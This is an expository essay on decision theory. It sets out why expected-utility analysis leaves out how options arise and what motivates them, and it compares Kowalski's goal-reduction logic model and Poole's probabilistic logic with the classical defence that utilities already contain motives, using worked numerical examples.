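# Motivation in decision theory: why expected-utility analysis leaves it out, and how goals and subgoals could be added

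## What expected-utility analysis takes as given

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, usually a person, ought to choose when the results of the choice are uncertain. Its orthodox form is expected-utility theory, which grew out of eighteenth-century debates about the value of gambles. The statistician Leonard Savage published its best-known modern version in 1954. Under this theory, an agent should work out how good each available action would be on average, weighting each possible result by its probability, and choose an action with the highest average. Economists and policy analysts apply this rule, and philosophers debate whether it captures rational choice.

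Expected-utility analysis compares the actions on a list but includes no method for drawing up that list. It also has no place for the agent's motivation, meaning the goal that leads her to consider an action. Robert Kowalski, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, criticizes the theory for these omissions and has proposed an account of decision-making that begins with goals. Defenders of the theory reply that the values an agent places on results already reflect whatever matters to her.

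### States, outcomes and the formula

Savage described a decision in terms of states of the world, outcomes and actions. A state is a way things might be that lies outside the agent's control and affects what she ends up with, such as rain or no rain. The states in a decision problem must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility. An outcome is the result of an action in a given state, and Savage set almost no limit on what it could include. The chapter *Decision Problems*, by a defender of expected utility, quotes his description of an outcome as "anything at all about which the person could possibly be concerned". An action, for Savage, is simply a function from states to outcomes, so it is fully specified by what it would lead to in each state.

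He required that the state and the action together settle the outcome, and that the action not affect which state obtains. A smoker deciding whether to quit cannot use "I live to be eighty" as a state, because quitting changes its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) suggests using her body's propensity to react to smoke instead. Outcomes must also be specific in every respect that matters to the agent. If lemonade is better on a hot day, the outcome must be "I drink lemonade in hot weather", not just "I drink lemonade".

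Two sets of numbers complete the apparatus. Each state has a probability, which most theorists read as the agent's degree of belief in it. Each outcome has a utility, a number that measures how strongly the agent prefers it, and which theorists usually recover from her preferences among gambles. If action $A$ leads to outcome $o_i$ in state $s_i$, and there are $n$ states, the expected utility of $A$ is

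$$EU(A) = P(s_1)\,U(o_1) + P(s_2)\,U(o_2) + \dots + P(s_n)\,U(o_n).$$

Classical decision theory holds that a rational agent chooses an available action with the highest expected utility. Rival versions differ over how to calculate the probability of an outcome when the action is evidence about the state but doesn't cause it. We can set this disagreement aside here, because picking up an umbrella neither causes rain nor is evidence that it will rain.

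### The umbrella

Kowalski (2010), in *Computational Logic and Human Thinking*, sets out the decision whether to take an umbrella when leaving home, and measures utility in candy bars. Staying dry is worth 2 and the nuisance of carrying an umbrella costs 1, so taking it is worth 1 whatever the weather. Leaving without it is worth 2 if the day is dry and −8 if it rains. With $P$ for the probability of rain, the decision table looks like this:

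| Action | It rains (probability $P$) | It does not rain (probability $1-P$) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take an umbrella | dry, carrying an umbrella: 1 | dry, carrying an umbrella: 1 | $P + (1-P) = 1$ |
| Leave without one | wet: −8 | dry: 2 | $-8P + 2(1-P) = 2 - 10P$ |

The two actions are equally good when $2 - 10P = 1$, that is, when the chance of rain is 10%. You should take the umbrella if the chance is higher and leave it at home if it is lower. At 30%, for instance, leaving it at home has an expected utility of −1, compared with 1 for taking it.

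The 10% depends on the spacing of the utilities as well as their order. Being dry with an umbrella sits nine-tenths of the way from the worst outcome (−8) to the best (2), so it is worth the same as a gamble with a one-in-ten chance of the worst and a nine-in-ten chance of the best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the importance of spacing with a similar decision in which the chance of rain is 60%. With utilities of 0 for wet, 5 for dry but encumbered and 10 for dry and unencumbered, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 to 4. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the order is the same, but leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which option ranks higher, but most other changes can.

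### Three omissions

Kowalski's table leaves out why the person is going out, which might be to post a letter or to attend a job interview. It also leaves out who decided that there were two actions to compare, and other ways to stay dry, such as wearing a raincoat, taking a taxi, waiting for an hour, or phoning instead of going. Kowalski objects that decision theory evaluates alternatives while "ignoring where the alternatives came from and the purposes that they serve", and elsewhere that it neglects how purposes relate to one another. These are separate complaints, though people tend to treat them as one.

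First, expected-utility analysis does not explain where the alternatives come from. It identifies the highest expected utility only among the rows that somebody has written down. Suppose there is also a raincoat by the door, which is less of a nuisance than the umbrella, so that wearing it is worth 1.5 in any weather. The raincoat has a higher utility than the umbrella in both columns, and going out with neither is now the best choice only when the chance of rain is below 5%. The figures and arithmetic in the original analysis were correct, yet for any chance of rain above 10% they led to an action that was not the best one available.

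Standard statements of the theory explicitly take the set of alternative actions as given. Pollock (2003), in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, begins his summary of the classical theory by assuming that the task is to choose from a set of alternative actions, and only then introduces outcomes, probabilities and utilities. *Decision Problems* traces this set to sources outside the theory, namely the agent's continuing projects and her natural and social surroundings, which supply the "givens" of the problem.

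Savage's theorem does not fill the gap, although it requires the agent to have preferences over every possible function from states to outcomes. With the two states and three distinct outcomes of the umbrella table there are nine such functions, and the table shows two of them. The other seven include actions nobody could choose to perform, such as one that leaves you soaked whether or not it rains. They do not include wearing a raincoat, because being dry in a raincoat is not among the three outcomes. Recent work on what economists call unawareness comes closer, because it concerns agents who suspect that they have overlooked some state or outcome. One proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Simon Grant and John Quiggin, is that such an agent should judge how likely and how serious the oversight is from her past experience of discovering things she had missed.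 That could make her rightly suspicious of a short table, but she would still have to think of the raincoat herself.

The table doesn't record the purpose of an action. Each cell describes a whole outcome and gives it a single utility. "Dry, carrying an umbrella" gets 1 because Kowalski added 2 for staying dry and subtracted 1 for carrying the umbrella, but the total doesn't show which part the agent was after. Two neighbours could have tables with the same probabilities and utilities. One takes an umbrella to keep off the rain. The other takes it to return it to the person she borrowed it from, and is merely glad to stay dry on the way. Nobody could tell from the two tables that they are doing different things.

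A change of purpose may well change the numbers. If the trip is to a job interview, getting wet might be worth −28 instead of −8, and then the umbrella is worth taking once the chance of rain passes about 3%. The calculation can handle this change, but the agent enters only the new number in the table, not the interview that explains it.

The remaining omission is structure among purposes. Expected-utility theory includes some means-end structure, but only two levels of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, agents want outcomes for their own sake and actions for the sake of outcomes. Ordinary purposes have more levels. Someone stays dry to look presentable, and wants to look presentable to get the job, which she may want for the salary. Each of these goals could have been reached in another way (a change of clothes in a bag would also make her presentable for the interview),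 and a two-level table cannot represent those relations.

An agent can fill one of these gaps without filling the others. A diner with a menu knows where her options came from, but she can't learn from it why she is eating out. The interview candidate may have her purpose clearly in mind and never think of the raincoat. A traveller can list cost, speed and comfort as things she cares about, and weight each one, without considering whether she wants speed for itself or only to catch a ferry. So a proposal that supplies goals does not automatically supply options, and a technique for inventing options may leave the structure of goals unclear.

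### A tree of goals

Computer scientists have a standard way of drawing the structure that the table lacks. Suppose the reason for going out is a library book that is due back today. Returning it in good condition is the top-level goal, the thing the person pursues for its own sake as far as this decision is concerned. Replacing a goal by a set of subgoals or actions that would achieve it is goal reduction, and the same goal may have several alternative reductions:

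- Return the book today, undamaged
  - *either* take it myself, which requires that
    - I get to the library before it closes (*either* walk *or* catch the bus), *and*
    - the book stays dry (*either* carry an umbrella *or* wrap the book in a plastic bag *or* wait for the rain to stop)
  - *or* send it with a neighbour, which requires that
    - the neighbour agrees to go, *and*
    - I hand over the book in time

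Kowalski calls this kind of diagram an and-or tree. An "or" branch leads from a goal to one of the alternative ways of reaching it. "And" branches join the subgoals that a single alternative requires. AI researchers have long used such trees for games like chess, where a player's own moves are the "or" branches and the opponent's replies are the "and" branches, since a winning plan has to deal with every reply. A complete plan picks one branch at each "or" and includes every branch at each "and". Here, two ways of travelling and three ways of protecting the book make six plans for going in person, and the plan involving the neighbour is a seventh.

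A means is anything in the tree that the person does or brings about to reach something higher up. A side effect is a consequence that is neither a goal nor a means to one. In this tree, the umbrella is a means to keeping the book dry, and if it also keeps the borrower dry, that is a welcome side effect. In Kowalski's table, the agent's own dryness was the only benefit. The action and the weather are the same in both cases, but the goal is different. Starting from the goal of keeping the book dry also makes it easier to think of the plastic bag. Someone who started from the question "umbrella or no umbrella?" would have little reason to consider it.

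The tree contains no probabilities or utilities, so it shows which plans would achieve the goal if all went well but doesn't help in choosing among the seven. To choose, one could turn each plan into a row of a decision table and apply the formula, counting side effects in the outcomes. Settling each branch separately would be risky because subgoals interfere with one another. Waiting for the rain to stop may use up the time before the library closes, and the umbrella hardly matters on the bus. Kowalski notes that subgoals often depend on each other in this way, so he often finds it more convenient to draw a simpler tree in which every node holds all the remaining subgoals of one alternative.

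Drawing a tree doesn't guarantee a full list of options either, because the tree grows too fast. If every goal has two alternative reductions, the tree has 1,024 branches after ten reductions and more than a thousand trillion after fifty. Whoever draws it has to stop somewhere, just as with drawing the table. *Decision Problems* treats this as a trade-off in describing any decision, since leaving out a relevant feature makes the choice worse and including every feature makes it impossible to complete. A good description of the umbrella decision includes the local weather but not dust storms on Mars.

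Writers disagree about whether the three omissions are faults in expected-utility theory. Kowalski set out to argue in his 2011 address, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Thinking*, that computational logic, his framework of goals and beliefs, "combines and improves upon" classical decision theory. *Decision Problems* instead treats identifiable options as a condition for using the theory, so where an agent cannot say what her options are, the theory is "not false but inapplicable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that expected-utility theory lacks the concepts to describe an agent's reasons for her preferences, but it also gives the reply that an outcome can include anything that matters to her, even the fact that she got there by lying. On that view, a purpose she cares about can be included in the table as part of an outcome.

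## The criticism and the goal-reduction model of Robert Kowalski

Kowalski makes his criticism in a chapter on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle in which the police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each a deal for testifying against the other. In Kowalski's version, a suspect who testifies serves three years if his partner also testifies and goes free if his partner refuses. A suspect who refuses serves six years if his partner testifies and one year if his partner also refuses. Kowalski calculates the expected utilities and finds that testifying is better however likely the partner is to testify. But the calculation doesn't explain why the suspect is choosing between these two actions, which is that the police have made a request and he has to respond to it. In the next chapter, *Motivations matter*, Kowalski (2011) calls this goal of responding "the motivation of the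 action you eventually choose" and complains that classical decision theory leaves motivation "unspecified".

He then sets decision theory beside three approaches from computer science, and marks whether each takes account of an action's motivation and of its consequences:

| Approach | Motivations | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Production systems | No | No |
| Decision theory | No | Yes |
| Classical planning | Yes | No |
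| Computational logic | Yes | Yes |

A production system is a program made of rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". When several rules apply at once, the program picks one by a simple procedure, such as taking the first on the list. Kowalski imagines an artificial wood louse that runs on rules like these. Its designer knows what the rules are for, but nothing inside the louse represents their purpose. Classical planning programs start from a stated goal and search for actions that would reach it, but they commonly ignore the other effects of those actions.

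The entries are coarse. Poole and Kanazawa, in *A Decision-Theoretic Abductive Basis for Planning* (1994), allow each plan that reaches the goal to have a cost or utility, so the "No" for planning and consequences describes usual practice in planning rather than a limit of it. The "Yes" for computational logic and consequences relies partly on decision theory, because Kowalski says that an agent may use its techniques to compare consequences.

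Kowalski also makes the practical objection that people making everyday decisions seldom have all the probabilities, utilities and time that an expected-utility calculation needs. Most of them probably rely on rules of thumb, such as taking an umbrella when there are dark clouds. He still treats the calculation as an ideal that good rules of thumb approximate. For important decisions, he recommends going back to one's goals and gives a list of steps paraphrased from *Smart Choices*, a guide by Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa.

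### From an event to a decision

Kowalski's own model represents an agent, which may be a person or a program, using abductive logic programming. In logic programming, a programmer writes knowledge as conditional sentences, and a computer draws conclusions from them. In abduction, one starts with something to explain or bring about and looks for assumptions that would make it true, as a doctor does when inferring a disease from symptoms. Kowalski treats planning as abduction too, since the agent starts with a goal and looks for actions that would achieve it.

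His main example is a passenger on the London Underground, where a notice tells people to press the alarm signal button to alert the driver. Suppose she sees a fire. She believes that a fire is an emergency, so she reasons forwards from the fire to the conclusion that there is an emergency. This conclusion meets the condition of a maintenance goal, a standing goal that applies only when its condition is true. Her goal is to respond to any emergency by dealing with it herself, getting help or escaping. Responding in one of these ways now becomes an achievement goal, something she has to bring about.

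She next reasons backwards, reading her beliefs from conclusion to conditions. She believes that she gets help if there is an emergency, she is on a train and she alerts the driver. The first two conditions already hold, so alerting the driver becomes a subgoal. She also believes that she alerts the driver if she presses the button. She can press the button directly, so the reduction stops there. Other beliefs lead from the same achievement goal to other plans, such as fighting the fire or moving away from it.

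Once she has several plans, she reasons forwards again, this time from each action as if she had already performed it. According to the notice, an alerted driver will stop if any part of the train is in a station. Otherwise, the driver will continue to the next station, where help is easier to give. There is also a £50 penalty for improper use. She compares the consequences, chooses and acts. Then she observes what has changed, and the cycle starts again. She may interrupt a plan to deal with something new.

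The direction of reasoning matters for motivation. Kowalski and Satoh, in *Obligation as Optimal Goal Satisfaction* (2018), point out that a passenger who perversely wanted a fine could use the penalty rule backwards to get one. She would have the same belief about the penalty as everyone else, but the fine would be a goal for her and a side effect for them. A record of how an action came up for consideration therefore preserves the goal behind it, which a decision table omits. For instance, the two neighbours with identical umbrella tables would have reached the same action from different goals.

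Kowalski suggests that people compile frequent chains of reasoning into shortcuts, so that they don't have to go through all these steps every time. One such shortcut is a rule to press the alarm button whenever there is a fire on the train that they can't deal with themselves. The shortcut saves time, but it omits the subgoal of alerting the driver. A passenger who knew only the shortcut would have no reason to shout if the button were broken.

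### The formal task

Kowalski condenses the agent's task into one line. Let $B$ be the agent's beliefs, $G$ her goals and $O$ her observations. She has to find a set $\Delta$ of actions and assumptions about the world such that

$$G \cup O \ \text{ is true in the minimal model of } \ B \cup \Delta.$$

The minimal model of a set of rules and facts contains every particular fact that follows from them, and anything that doesn't follow counts as false. In Kowalski's example, the passenger observes smoke and has three beliefs: a fire produces smoke, any fire is an emergency, and pressing the alarm button gets her help. If $\Delta$ is empty, nothing implies that there is smoke, so the observation comes out false. Adding "there is a fire" makes the observation true, but it also implies an emergency. The maintenance goal is now false, because there is an emergency and she is not responding to it.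 Adding "I press the alarm button" implies that she gets help, which makes the goal true. The solution is therefore

$$\Delta = \{\text{there is a fire},\ \text{I press the alarm button}\}.$$

The fire explains the smoke, and pressing the button achieves the goal.

Other solutions are possible if the passenger has more beliefs. Kowalski and Satoh use a similar example in which a prank can also cause smoke. If she assumes a prank, she can explain the smoke without concluding that there is an emergency. Her maintenance goal is a conditional, which counts as true when its condition is false, so the goal is satisfied and she can stay in her seat.

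If she chose between these solutions by asking which world she would rather live in, she would assume the prank, which would be wishful thinking. She can decide whether to press the button but not whether there is a fire, and $\Delta$ contains both kinds of item. Kowalski therefore combines two measures of value, judging actions by expected utility and explanations by probability and explanatory power.

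### Probabilities on the conditions of rules

Kowalski takes his treatment of uncertainty from David Poole, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia. One of Kowalski's examples is a rule about a lottery, that anyone who buys a ticket and has the winning number becomes rich. The rule has no exceptions and the player controls whether she buys a ticket, so the only uncertain condition is that her number wins, which Kowalski gives a probability of 0.0001.

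Poole (1997), in *The Independent Choice Logic for modelling multiple agents under uncertainty*, builds a whole logic on this division. It starts from sets of mutually exclusive propositions, such as "I fight the fire", "I escape" and "I press the alarm". The agent selects one proposition from each set that she controls. Poole treats nature as a further agent that controls the remaining sets, and gives each proposition in them a probability. A logic program then works out what follows from all these selections. Each complete combination of selections produces one possible world, and rules in the program give that world a utility. For a single agent with strategy $\sigma$, the expected utility is

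$$EU(\sigma) = \sum_{w} P_\sigma(w)\,U(w),$$

where the sum runs over all the possible worlds $w$. The probability of a world is the product of the probabilities of the selections that make it up.

This approach also works for unreliable actions. Poole and Kanazawa describe a world of toy blocks in which an attempt to put one block on another succeeds with probability 0.8, ends with the block dropped with probability 0.15, and topples the tower with probability 0.05. They write an exceptionless rule for each result, with an extra condition such as "the attempt succeeds", and assign the probabilities to those conditions. A condition can hold even if nobody attempts the action, just as it can be true that the alarm would have worked if someone had pressed it.

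Multiplying probabilities is correct only if nature's selections are independent, and in a fire they may well not be. A large fire is harder to put out and also more likely to block the exit. Poole and Kanazawa can represent such dependence by adding hypotheses, here about the size of the fire, on which both conditions depend.

### A fire on the train

With some invented numbers, the passenger's problem can go all the way from a goal to a choice. Suppose three conditions lie outside her control: whether the fire is small enough to put out, whether the way along the train is clear, and whether help arrives in time if she presses the alarm. She can perform one of three actions, and each condition can be true or false, so there are $3 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 24$ possible worlds. But only one condition matters to each action, which reduces the calculation to a single line for each:

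| Action | If it works | If it fails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight the fire | probability 0.5, worth 10 | probability 0.5, worth −20 | $5 - 10 = -5$ |
| Escape along the train | probability 0.9, worth 2 | probability 0.1, worth −20 | $1.8 - 2 = -0.2$ |
| Press the alarm | probability 0.8, worth 8 | probability 0.2, worth −10 | $6.4 - 2 = 4.4$ |

If the passenger had thought only of fighting and escaping, she would have compared −5 with −0.2 and escaped. By reducing the goal of getting help, she finds a third option, pressing the alarm, which is better than escaping by 4.6. If help arrives in time with probability $p$, pressing the alarm is worth $18p - 10$, so it is better than escaping whenever $p$ is above about 0.54, even if $p$ is not exactly 0.8.

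The passenger finds the alarm by goal reduction only because she has the right beliefs. Kowalski's diagram of a person's goals and beliefs before she reads the emergency notice includes shouting to the driver, asking other passengers for help, running away and confronting the emergency, but not the button. A second diagram adds the information from the notice, including the button. Backward reasoning can retrieve beliefs and connect them into a plan that the passenger had never considered as a whole, but it can't supply a belief she lacks. In the formal version, $\Delta$ also has to come from a fixed set of candidate actions and assumptions. The model therefore still takes beliefs and a set of simple actions as given, but the agent can build many options from them instead of starting with a list of complete options.

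The options a person can find also depend on how they word the goal. In Kowalski's logical version of the umbrella problem, which he describes as simplified, the goal requires a person who goes outside either to take an umbrella or to leave without one. The goal already contains both options, so reasoning backwards from it could not lead to a raincoat. Reasoning backwards from the goal "if I go outside, then I stay dry" could lead to one.

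### Where the ranking comes from

In Kowalski's treatment of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the goals contribute little to the ranking of options. He solves the problem three times with the same maintenance goal and the same beliefs about jail sentences, changing only the utilities, which come from outside the logic. When the suspect cares only about his own years in jail, testifying is always better. When he gives his partner's years equal weight, refusing is never worse. When he gives them half weight, refusing is better if the partner has less than a 50% chance of testifying. Kowalski says that one could blame the first result on the suspect's selfish utilities rather than on decision theory.

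He returned to the subject in a 2018 paper with Ken Satoh of Japan's National Institute of Informatics. The paper is mainly about deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, but it makes the ranking an explicit part of the framework by adding an ordering in which some models are better than others and some pairs may be unranked. The task is to find a $\Delta$ that satisfies the goals and produces a model that no other solution improves on. An act is obligatory if it is true in all the best models.

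Borrowers can break a library's rule against keeping books past their return date, so Kowalski and Satoh rewrite it as a goal with a less attractive alternative: if a book is overdue and you still have it, you are liable to a fine. The rewritten rule can always be satisfied, and a separate preference would make returning the book better than becoming liable. They treat Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man in occupied France similarly. He feels obliged both to join the Resistance and to stay with his elderly mother. Each choice violates one obligation, and doing neither violates both. The two choices give equally good best models, so he is obliged to do one or the other, but neither in particular.

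The paper also gives a more precise version of the criticism of decision theory. Kowalski and Satoh approve of separating thought about goals from the comparison of actions, as programmers do when they first specify what counts as a correctly coloured map and then ask for the solution with the fewest colours. But they consider the classical theory "too extreme" because it also ignores the relationship between thinking and deciding. They group their own approach with practical decision analysis, which separates the two activities but keeps them connected.

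They don't say what the ordering should be. It may come from a cost function, from the order in which someone wrote the rules, or from priorities among assumptions, and they are explicitly "neutral about the manner in which preferences are specified". On the burning train, different rankings would pick different actions from the same tree:

| Way of ranking | Action chosen | Reason |
|---|---|---|
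| Order in which the goal lists the responses | Fight the fire | Dealing with it herself comes first |
| Best possible result | Fight the fire | 10, against 8 and 2 |
| Highest probability of success | Escape | 0.9, against 0.8 and 0.5 |
| Least bad failure | Press the alarm | −10, against −20 and −20 |
| Highest expected utility | Press the alarm | 4.4, against −0.2 and −5 |

None of these is far-fetched. Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, tries rules in the order in which the programmer wrote them. Poole and Kanazawa recommend ranking by probability of success to anyone who cares only about reaching a goal. Such a person would give a utility of 1 to worlds in which the goal is reached and 0 to all others, then maximise expected utility. In this example that leads the passenger to escape, so even an agent who cares only about her goal needs to say how much better some ways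 of achieving it are than others.

The 2018 definition compares complete models rather than gambles, so an agent who follows it may choose an action for its best possible result. Suppose the passenger may add the assumption "the fire is small enough to put out" to $\Delta$, and she ranks models by utility. The best model is then the one in which she fights the fire and puts it out, so she would have to fight it, even though that action has the lowest expected utility. To avoid this, she has to separate what she can choose from what she can only estimate, as Poole does, and she needs numerical utilities as well as an ordering.

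### Rules as goals, and a return of the list

In *Two Kinds of Rules* (2025), Kowalski argues that the reactive rules in production systems are implicitly goals, which an agent satisfies by making them true. People usually treat these rules as instructions for changing the state of a system, with no logical meaning. Kowalski sees ordinary logical rules as beliefs that help the agent make those goals true.

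This changes the first row of his 2011 table. The wood louse now has goals, though its designer never labelled them that way. But this is a limited kind of motivation. If "when there is a fire, press the alarm" is a goal, it motivates pressing the alarm but doesn't explain the purpose of pressing it. Explaining that requires a link to a higher goal, such as getting help, and calling the rule a goal doesn't create that link.

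Reading rules as goals also reveals more ways to satisfy them. The passenger can make "if there is an emergency, I respond" true by responding or by preventing the emergency. Kowalski and Fariba Sadri found in 2016 that their efficient method for running reactive rules omits prevention. A program using it would respond to fires but would never put out a cigarette to prevent one. Even with a complete set of beliefs, the program would consider fewer options than its goals allow.

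A separate line of research adds expected utility to logic programs. In *Solving Decision Theory Problems with Probabilistic Answer Set Programming*, Azzolini, Bellodi and colleagues (2024) let a programmer mark some statements as decisions, attach probabilities to others, and give utilities to any statement that matters. The program then searches for the best set of decisions. In answer set programming, one possible world may have several acceptable models, and Azzolini and colleagues don't assume that any model is more likely than another. Each set of decisions therefore has a lower and an upper expected utility.

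Their marketing example shows the effect. A company can send personal advertisements to Anna and Bob, at a cost of 2 each. Anna goes shopping with probability 0.8 and Bob with probability 0.5. If Anna shops after seeing the advertisement, she buys either spaghetti, worth 6 to the company, or steak, worth 1. Bob buys spaghetti or beans, each worth 7. The company has only one packet of spaghetti.

| Who receives an advertisement | Lower expected utility | Upper expected utility |
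|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Anna | −1.2 | 2.8 |
| Bob | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Both | 0.3 | 4.3 |

A cautious company would advertise only to Bob, and an optimistic one would advertise to both. The program returns both answers, so somebody still has to choose between them.

The program also starts from a given list, in this case a list of individual decisions that the programmer has to write down. With $n$ decisions, it considers all $2^n$ combinations, so it may find one that nobody had thought of. It doesn't need a motivating goal to generate these combinations, since the utilities alone determine which one it picks.

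Azzolini and colleagues also run into a problem that affects any attempt to combine Kowalski's goals with Poole's probabilities. Kowalski's goals are formally constraints, sentences that every solution must make true. Poole excludes constraints from his logic because he requires every combination of selections to be possible. A constraint that forbids combining two of the agent's own actions only removes some plans, but a constraint on facts outside her control removes possible worlds along with their probability. In one example from Azzolini and colleagues, two independent facts have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, and a constraint forbids them to hold together. The remaining worlds have a total probability of 0.88, and the program reports the missing 0.12 separately.

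This could be dangerous on the train. If the passenger's goal excluded every world in which her response failed and she added up what was left, fighting the fire would be worth 5 and escaping 1.8, because she would have left out the cases in which she is hurt. To compare risky plans, she has to include the worlds in which she doesn't reach her goal. Poole and Kanazawa similarly say of planning in general that when actions can fail, there may be no goal in the classical sense, because the planner also has to consider how good or bad the other possible results would be.

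### Does the model replace decision theory?

In Kowalski's model, an agent can still use the expected-utility rule to choose between actions. The abstract of his talk *The Logical Way to Be Artificially Intelligent* describes an agent deciding between actions "by using decision theory or simply by using heuristics". If the agent uses decision theory, the earlier steps supply some of its inputs. Backward reasoning produces the rows of the table, and forward reasoning fills in the outcomes, but the probabilities and utilities must come from elsewhere. On this reading, the model improves on classical decision theory by covering more of the process of deciding, without changing the rule for choosing.

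Poole's work raises the question of whether the process needs goals at all. His agents have utilities for different situations, and he says that beliefs, desires and intentions "aren't essential to agenthood". He adds that agents that have them may perform better, but this claim needs testing. If he is right, goals in Kowalski's model could be useful for finding options but unnecessary once the agent has found them all.

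Kowalski's own examples partly support this view. The suspect's goal is to respond to the police, which he achieves whether he testifies or refuses. A goal that every option satisfies can't help him choose among them. It also poorly describes what he wants, which is presumably to stay out of jail. That wish appears only in the utilities. A more demanding goal, such as "I go free", would describe his motive better, but as a strict requirement it would rule out refusing before the options were compared, even for a suspect who cared enough about his partner to prefer it.

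Constraints, by contrast, can change the choice even when the list of options is complete. Kowalski writes a constraint as a conditional that ends in "false", so a plan that meets its conditions is not a solution, whatever its expected utility. In his discussion of runaway trolleys, he uses one to rule out killing a person who threatens nobody. He defends such constraints largely on practical grounds. People often lack the time or knowledge to work out the best action, and some would choose utilities that served themselves at the expense of others. A simple prohibition is easier to apply and harder to manipulate. But people break prohibitions, and a constraint that simply ends in "false" gives an agent who has already violated it no guidance about what to do next. Kowalski left that problem largely open in 2011. He and Satoh later addressed it by adding penalties and other second-best responses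 to the goal, as with the library fine. An agent can then satisfy the goal by accepting the penalty, and whether she should depends again on the ranking.

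## The reply that utilities already contain motivation

Poole's agents have utilities but do not need goals, and a defender of classical decision theory can make a similar claim about people. On this view, the theory leaves motives out on purpose because utilities already reflect whatever motives contribute to a choice. Much of the support for this defence comes from representation theorems, which derive utilities from an agent's preferences without assuming anything about why she has them.

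### Utilities without motives

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published one such theorem in 1944. It concerns lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities, and it measures utilities by equivalent gambles, as in the umbrella example. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If Bangkok is as good to you as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, its utility is 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

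This works only if your preferences fit together. You must be able to rank any two lotteries, and your rankings must never run in a circle. If you rank one option between two others, some lottery over those two must be exactly as good as the one in the middle. Finally, if you prefer one lottery to another, mixing both with the same chance of a third must not reverse your preference. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet these four conditions exactly when there is a utility function $u$ such that, for any two lotteries $L$ and $L'$,

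$$L' \text{ is at least as good as } L \iff \sum_k p'_k\,u(o_k) \ \ge\ \sum_k p_k\,u(o_k),$$

where $p_k$ and $p'_k$ are the probabilities that $L$ and $L'$ give to outcome $o_k$.

Savage's 1954 theorem does not assume known probabilities but derives them from preferences, along with utilities. If you would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails, and you care only about the prize, you must think heads more likely. Savage listed six conditions on preferences among actions. The most disputed is the sure-thing principle, under which an agent comparing two actions should ignore any state in which both have the same outcome. He proved that preferences meeting all six conditions determine a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

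None of these conditions involves a motive. Bangkok would be at 0.75 whether you put Cardiff first because you love rugby, because your mother lives there, or because you think all three cities are dreadful and Cardiff is the least bad. Marrone (2024), in *Reasons, Actions, Expected Utility, Motivations*, stresses that von Neumann and Morgenstern's result represents an ordering of preferences and does not describe anything in the agent's mind. He links this restraint to the behaviourism of their time.

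This restraint makes the theory general. It applies equally to a thief, a nurse and a pension fund, while a version with particular goals built in would not. The defender can also use this restraint to answer the case of the two neighbours with identical umbrella tables. The neighbours want different things, but if their probabilities and utilities really are the same, the same action is best for both, and an adviser doesn't need to know their motives.

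### What a utility measures

The claim that utilities contain motives differs from the claim that the theory can do without them, and it depends on what a preference is. On a behaviourist reading, which economists call revealed preference, to prefer coffee to tea is just to choose coffee or be disposed to choose it. On a mentalist reading, a preference is a judgement that one option is better, and this judgement explains the choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take the mentalist view, though some still defend the behaviourist one, at least for empirical economics.

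On the behaviourist reading, utilities can't supply a motive. If the utility of apples merely summarises a shopper's choice of apples, it can't explain why she picks them. Choices are also hard to interpret. Marrone imagines walking into a greengrocer's and coming out with a kilo of apples. He may prefer apples to peaches, he may have wanted peaches but found them too expensive, or he may just have bought something in the first shop he passed.

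The theorems alone therefore don't establish that utilities contain motivation. That claim also needs the mentalist reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* raise the possibility of an agent who satisfies Savage's conditions although her preferences among actions have little to do with her beliefs and desires. The probabilities and utilities derived from her preferences would fit them perfectly but misdescribe her mind. The *Notes* reply that the best explanation of such orderly preferences is that they come from beliefs and desires like those the numbers describe. This explanation is plausible for most people most of the time, but it is a psychological claim and needs its own evidence.

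### Pricing a means

Kowalski also complained that the theory neglects subgoals. Here the defence is at its best, because expected utility puts a price on any means to an end. Suppose that getting into her office tonight is worth 10 to someone and failing is worth 0. Without a key her chance is 0.2, since a cleaner might let her in. With the key it is 0.7, since the lock sometimes jams. The key is worth the difference it makes:

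$$0.7 \times 10 \;-\; 0.2 \times 10 \;=\; 5.$$

The same calculation applies to ways of obtaining the means. If a phone call has a 0.6 chance of producing the key, the call is worth $0.6 \times 5 = 3$, and she should make it if it costs her less than that. If she learns that the door is already open, the key loses its value, and no subgoal has to be deleted. Giving the key a separate utility would count its value twice. If she added 5 to every outcome in which she has the key, she would value it at 10 and might pay a locksmith 8 for something that brings her only 5.

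Gathering information is also a means to an end. In Kowalski's umbrella table, with a 30% chance of rain, the best action is taking the umbrella, and its expected value is 1 candy bar. With a free and perfect forecast, you would take the umbrella on wet days and leave it on dry ones, which raises the expected value to $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 2 = 1.7$. The forecast is worth the difference, 0.7 candy bars. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility will always look at free evidence that may be relevant to her decision.

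The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of the theory drops Savage's division between actions and outcomes and gives a desirability to every proposition the agent thinks possible, including "I have the key". A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each way is if the proposition is true. Having the key has a desirability of 7, and not having it has a desirability of 2. Each way a proposition could be true can be split up and evaluated by the same method, so Jeffrey's theory, unlike Savage's, can value means at any depth.

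Still, the 5 is only a total, so it doesn't show why she values the key. The key could also have a utility of 5 if it did nothing for her chances and she just liked old keys, but then a spare key card would not be a substitute.

### Writing the motive into the outcome

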